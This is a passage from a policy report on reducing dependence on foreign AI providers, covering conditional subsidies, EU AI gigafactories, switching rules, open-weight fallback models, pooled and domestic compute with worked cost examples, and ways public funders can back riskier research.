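A government that offers a company money, land or faster approval can make its help depend on results. In 2017 the US state of Wisconsin promised the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn nearly $3 billion, mostly in tax credits, for a $10 billion factory with 13,000 jobs. The state would pay only as Foxconn invested and hired. Foxconn built far less than it had planned, and in 2021 a new contract cut the maximum subsidy to $80 million. Local authorities did worse, because they had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes. Microsoft later bought much of the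 land for data centres.

Paying after each milestone is safer than paying first and relying on a repayment clause, because a company that has run out of money cannot repay. This matters most with heavily indebted neoclouds such as Nscale.

Governments can also bargain without spending money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster approval for data centres that meet public goals, and Australia has promised priority to those that fund renewable energy and share benefits with local communities. A company could lose its priority if it missed a deadline for buying the site or signing a customer. Requiring even a modest financial commitment deters weak projects. Industry insiders told a conference that two-thirds of data centres' requests for power "vanish" when developers have to pay.

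Contracts can also protect access to a service. Woodward and Rogoyski advise customers to ask for notice before a supplier withdraws a service, and for help moving to another supplier. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and AWS have promised European customers that they will go to court to challenge orders to suspend services, and will pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of European privacy law.

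The main weakness of a contract is that it cannot override the law of the supplier's country. Anthropic gave its customers no notice in June 2026 because the American order took effect immediately. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate directly with the US government for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exemptions for allies and some form of remedy. Such an agreement would address the cause of the problem, but a future administration could ignore it in a crisis.

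### Reserving capacity for public research

A host government could ask for a share of a data centre's computing time instead of a tax payment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Giving 5% of its computing time to public research would therefore cost the owner up to $120 million a year, and less as the chips aged. A government that got the site running a year sooner would save the owner about $550 million, so it could ask for that 5% for more than four years and still leave the company slightly better off. It could not get as much if a neighbouring country offered the same speed and asked for nothing in return.

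The EU plans to buy a share of the computing time at its AI gigafactories. Under the rules, companies pay to build each site, and public bodies commit in advance to buying time once it is running. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU limits its own commitment to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating countries must at least match it. This guarantees the public a share of the time, and public bodies don't pay for a site that never opens.

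The owners still have to sell the remaining capacity. The tender lets hyperscalers become major customers, and the services they run there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future, a European think tank, objects that the project may come to depend on the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. The objection is fair, but a site that went bankrupt for lack of customers would help European researchers even less. Reserved time also gives no protection if the operator must obey an order to shut down.

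### Making it easier to switch

A government can reduce lock-in by regulating the terms on which customers leave. The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025. As adopted, it lets cloud companies require no more than two months' notice from a departing customer and normally gives them another 30 days to complete the move. From January 2027, it also bans switching charges.

If new rules halved the ministry's switching cost in the earlier example, the surcharge its cloud company could add would fall from £2 million a year to £1 million, so the ministry would gain even if it never switched companies.

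Regulators can abolish a fee more easily than they can reduce the work of moving to another provider. But the ministry can reduce that work by choosing common formats and open-source software from the start, though it may have to give up some convenient features.

Rules that make it easier to switch providers help only if customers have a suitable alternative. Most large cloud providers are American, so moving from Microsoft to Amazon may lower the price without reducing exposure to US government orders. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models. In practice, those countries are the United States and China, and few European ministries would give sensitive work to a Chinese cloud provider.

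### Open-weight models as a fallback

An organisation can use a foreign model for everyday work and keep an open-weight model ready in case it loses access. Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the open-weight model on machines in the organisation's own country, because a government could block a download site as easily as an online service. The organisation also needs enough chips to run the model, and its staff should regularly practise switching to it.

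Keeping an open-weight model as a fallback has become a better option as these models have improved. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. This suggests that a fallback can do difficult work, though less reliably. The test measured only hacking, so a hospital cannot infer from it how well the model summarises patient records.

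Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. At the earlier estimate of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip in a large cluster, one installation would cost about $2 million to $3 million. Serving a whole government would take many more installations. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that secure national capacity for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than $10 million.

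Falling back on open-weight models also leaves a government dependent on other countries. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and China could stop its companies from releasing future models. In July the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies published a statement defending open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. If either government imposed restrictions, countries could keep running the models they had already downloaded but might not get new ones. A government that relies on open-weight models therefore has an interest in their continued release, even though users can remove the safeguards and criminals can use the models too.

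### Pooling compute with allies

Several countries can share facilities that none of them could afford alone. The EU has expanded its gigafactory plan from four or five sites to as many as seven. Eighteen member states have signed an agreement to buy computing time together, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*. The EU could give up to €500 million to each of four projects and up to €1 billion to each of three larger ones, for a maximum of €5 billion. An equal amount from the member states would bring public funding to the €10 billion reported in Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The EU expects private investors to add more than €20 billion.

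Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the EU money already committed to the gigafactories at about €1 billion. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, which governments have yet to agree. If they cut this funding, companies that have built the first phase will have fewer guaranteed sales for the second.

Pooling also takes time, because each country has its own budget process. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. Companies may still have been interested, since bidders often wait until the last days. In November EuroHPC extended the deadline for one of the two parts of the competition again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection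 of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures and commit funds.

At least one cross-border group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, plans to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026).

The pooled sites will still need American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to secure supplies for the winners, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. A large joint buyer may get better terms than a small country would, but an American export ban would stop deliveries to all seven sites at once.

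Other proposals would have countries share more than buildings. *Blueprint for multinational AI development*, published in November 2025, suggests that "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China, pool their data and share the cost of pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in such countries. But many of them work for American companies, and the proposal acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* recommends that countries share only what needs scale and keep control of their own applications. They would also make binding promises to buy from one another's companies, which could use the guaranteed sales to raise money.

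Phillips-Robins and colleagues want a looser coalition that includes the United States. This would bring in the best chips and the most capital but do little to protect members from American decisions. A coalition without the United States would protect them better but have worse chips and less capital. In either case, members should agree in advance who gets computing time in a crisis, because the country that hosts the machines will be tempted to serve itself first.

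### Domestic public compute

State-owned supercomputers such as Isambard-AI give a government the most control over who uses them, and usually cost it the most. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% involve at least one foreign partner, usually American. According to the index, national data centres mostly move a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another.

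An insurance calculation with invented numbers helps show when the extra control is worth paying for. Suppose foreign capacity costs 1 per unit a year and equally good domestic capacity costs 1.6, so the premium for independence is 0.6. Suppose also that the foreign supplier has a 5% chance each year of cutting the country off.

A cut-off would cause a loss of 20 for a hospital's emergency system. The expected loss is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 a year, which is more than the premium, so domestic capacity is worth buying. For an office assistant that drafts letters, the loss would be 5 and the expected loss only 0.25 a year, so the government should use the foreign service and accept the risk. The expected loss equals the premium when a cut-off would cause a loss of 12.

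The answer changes with the probability of a cut-off:

| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Expected loss for the emergency system | Expected loss for the office assistant | Worth the premium of 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.05 | Neither |
| 3% | 0.6 | 0.15 | Break-even for the emergency system |
| 5% | 1.0 | 0.25 | Emergency system only |
| 12% | 2.4 | 0.6 | Emergency system, break-even for the assistant |
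| 20% | 4.0 | 1.0 | Both |

Nobody knows the true probability. In the four years since ChatGPT appeared, one government order has led to the worldwide withdrawal of a leading model. That rate implies a probability of 25% a year, enough to justify domestic capacity for both uses. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks and involved models that few people relied on. The US government has never cut an allied country off from AI for a year, so the chance of a loss as large as 20 may be well below 1%.

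Expected loss also leaves out part of the harm. A national cut-off would hurt most people at once, probably during a wider crisis, so the government could not spread the loss as easily as it can with a failed research grant. It should therefore be willing to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to protect essential services.

#### When domestic capacity needs foreign chips

The calculation so far assumes that domestic capacity prevents the whole loss. Suppose the foreign government also stops selling chips, and the domestic operator normally replaces a quarter of its chips each year. If every chip fails at four years old, an average of one-eighth of the chips will be missing during a one-year embargo. Domestic capacity then prevents about seven-eighths of the emergency system's loss and is worth 0.875 a year, still more than the premium.

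In a four-year embargo, half the chips would be missing on average. If the total loss were again 20, domestic capacity would be worth only 0.5, less than it costs. Operators could reduce the shortage by running old chips for longer. But if the domestic data centre ran only a closed American model, the premium the government paid for it might prevent none of the loss.

#### Comparing it with a fallback

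A cheaper partial measure may be a better purchase than full domestic capacity. Suppose an open-weight fallback costs 0.1 per unit a year and prevents 60% of the loss from a cut-off. If the chance of a cut-off is 5%, the fallback saves 0.6 for the emergency system, a net gain of 0.5. Full domestic capacity saves 1.0 but costs 0.6, a net gain of 0.4. The fallback is worthwhile even for the office assistant, where it saves 0.15 and costs 0.1.

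If the fallback prevented only 40% of the emergency system's loss, its net gain would fall to 0.3, and full domestic capacity would be better. A government can estimate this percentage by disconnecting the foreign model for a day and seeing how much work its staff can still do, but it has no comparable way to measure the chance of a cut-off. It could keep the cost of the fallback down by using its chips for public research in normal times and giving them to hospitals and ministries in an emergency.

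### Letting public funders take more risk

None of these measures would give a country its own advanced chips or a much cheaper way to train models. Either would take research with a high chance of failure, which public funders tend to turn down. Funders are trying several ways to support more of it, but there is not yet good evidence of how well most of them work.

#### Staged grants

A funder can pay for a small test first and continue only if the result is promising. Suppose it backs 100 ambitious projects, of which ten will succeed, and a full grant costs 1. If the first 0.2 of each grant pays for a test, and the tests screen out 60 of the 90 failures and none of the successes, the testing costs 20. Finishing the remaining 40 projects at 0.8 each costs 32. The funder gets the same ten successes for 52 instead of the 100 it would spend on funding every project in full.

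The saving depends on the first stage being cheap. If that stage used 0.8 of each grant, as it might in a field that needs costly equipment, the total would be 88. Staging should therefore suit many AI experiments better than it suits much of the natural sciences. Evidence from venture capital gives this some support. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that after Amazon's cloud made it cheaper to start a software business, investors made more small first investments in untested companies and abandoned more of them.

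A funder can also stop too soon, as the slow start of the Howard Hughes investigators suggests.

#### Partial lotteries and golden tickets

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject weak proposals and may select the very best for funding directly. The funder then draws lots among proposals that are good enough to fund but hard to rank. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and the British Academy have used versions of this.

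New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the applicants, and 63% of the 126 who replied found a lottery acceptable for these grants, while 25% did not. Only 40% supported it for other types of grant. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may not save as much work as supporters hope. The survey did not test whether the lottery led to bolder or better research.

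A lottery cannot help a proposal that reviewers reject before the draw. A "golden ticket" may help more, because it lets one panel member fund a proposal even if the others disagree. The proposal in the earlier example that scored 10, 10 and 3 would be funded if either of the reviewers who gave it a 10 used a ticket. In simulations by Feliciani and colleagues, golden tickets reduced the disadvantage of novel proposals, while partial lotteries did so only in some cases. Simulations depend on assumptions about how reviewers behave, so they are weaker evidence than a trial with real grants.

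Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* suggests a way to test funding by lottery. The funder would randomly assign proposals to either a lottery or ordinary review, then compare what the two groups produced. The comparison would take years, but it would separate the effect of the lottery from differences between applicants.

#### Programme managers with discretion

Funders can also let a knowledgeable official choose projects without a panel's agreement. DARPA and Britain's ARIA work this way, but the National Science Foundation has left money for exploratory grants unspent, which suggests that giving officials this freedom is not enough on its own.

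A funder could require managers to commit their whole budget, and could judge them on their best results over several years. This might encourage managers to take more risk, but it would also make it easier for them to give money to friends, or to weak projects at the end of the year. If the funder published its reasons for each award, including awards to projects that later fail, auditors could check those reasons without making every failure look like misconduct.

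#### Judging a portfolio

A funder that judges its projects as a portfolio could set aside part of its budget for ambitious proposals and compare them only with each other. Franzoni and Veugelers think separate competitions may work better, because high-quality conventional proposals tend to win a single one. Reviewers place about twice as much weight on a proposal's methods as on its potential impact, which favours work that is already well developed. If reviewers scored the value of success separately from its probability, the funder could at least see which proposals could lead to a breakthrough.

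The Good Science Project wants programmes for risky research to require that most projects fail. That would make failure easier for officials to defend, but they could meet the requirement by funding bad science. The total value of a programme's results is a better measure, though it takes longer to assess.

A portfolio can also be unfair to applicants, because a panel may have to reject a better proposal to keep the right balance of risk. It protects the funder only if the projects fail independently. If the fifty ambitious projects in the earlier example all relied on the same unproven chip, they would succeed or fail together, and their chance of beating fifty safe ones would fall from about 89% to 10%.
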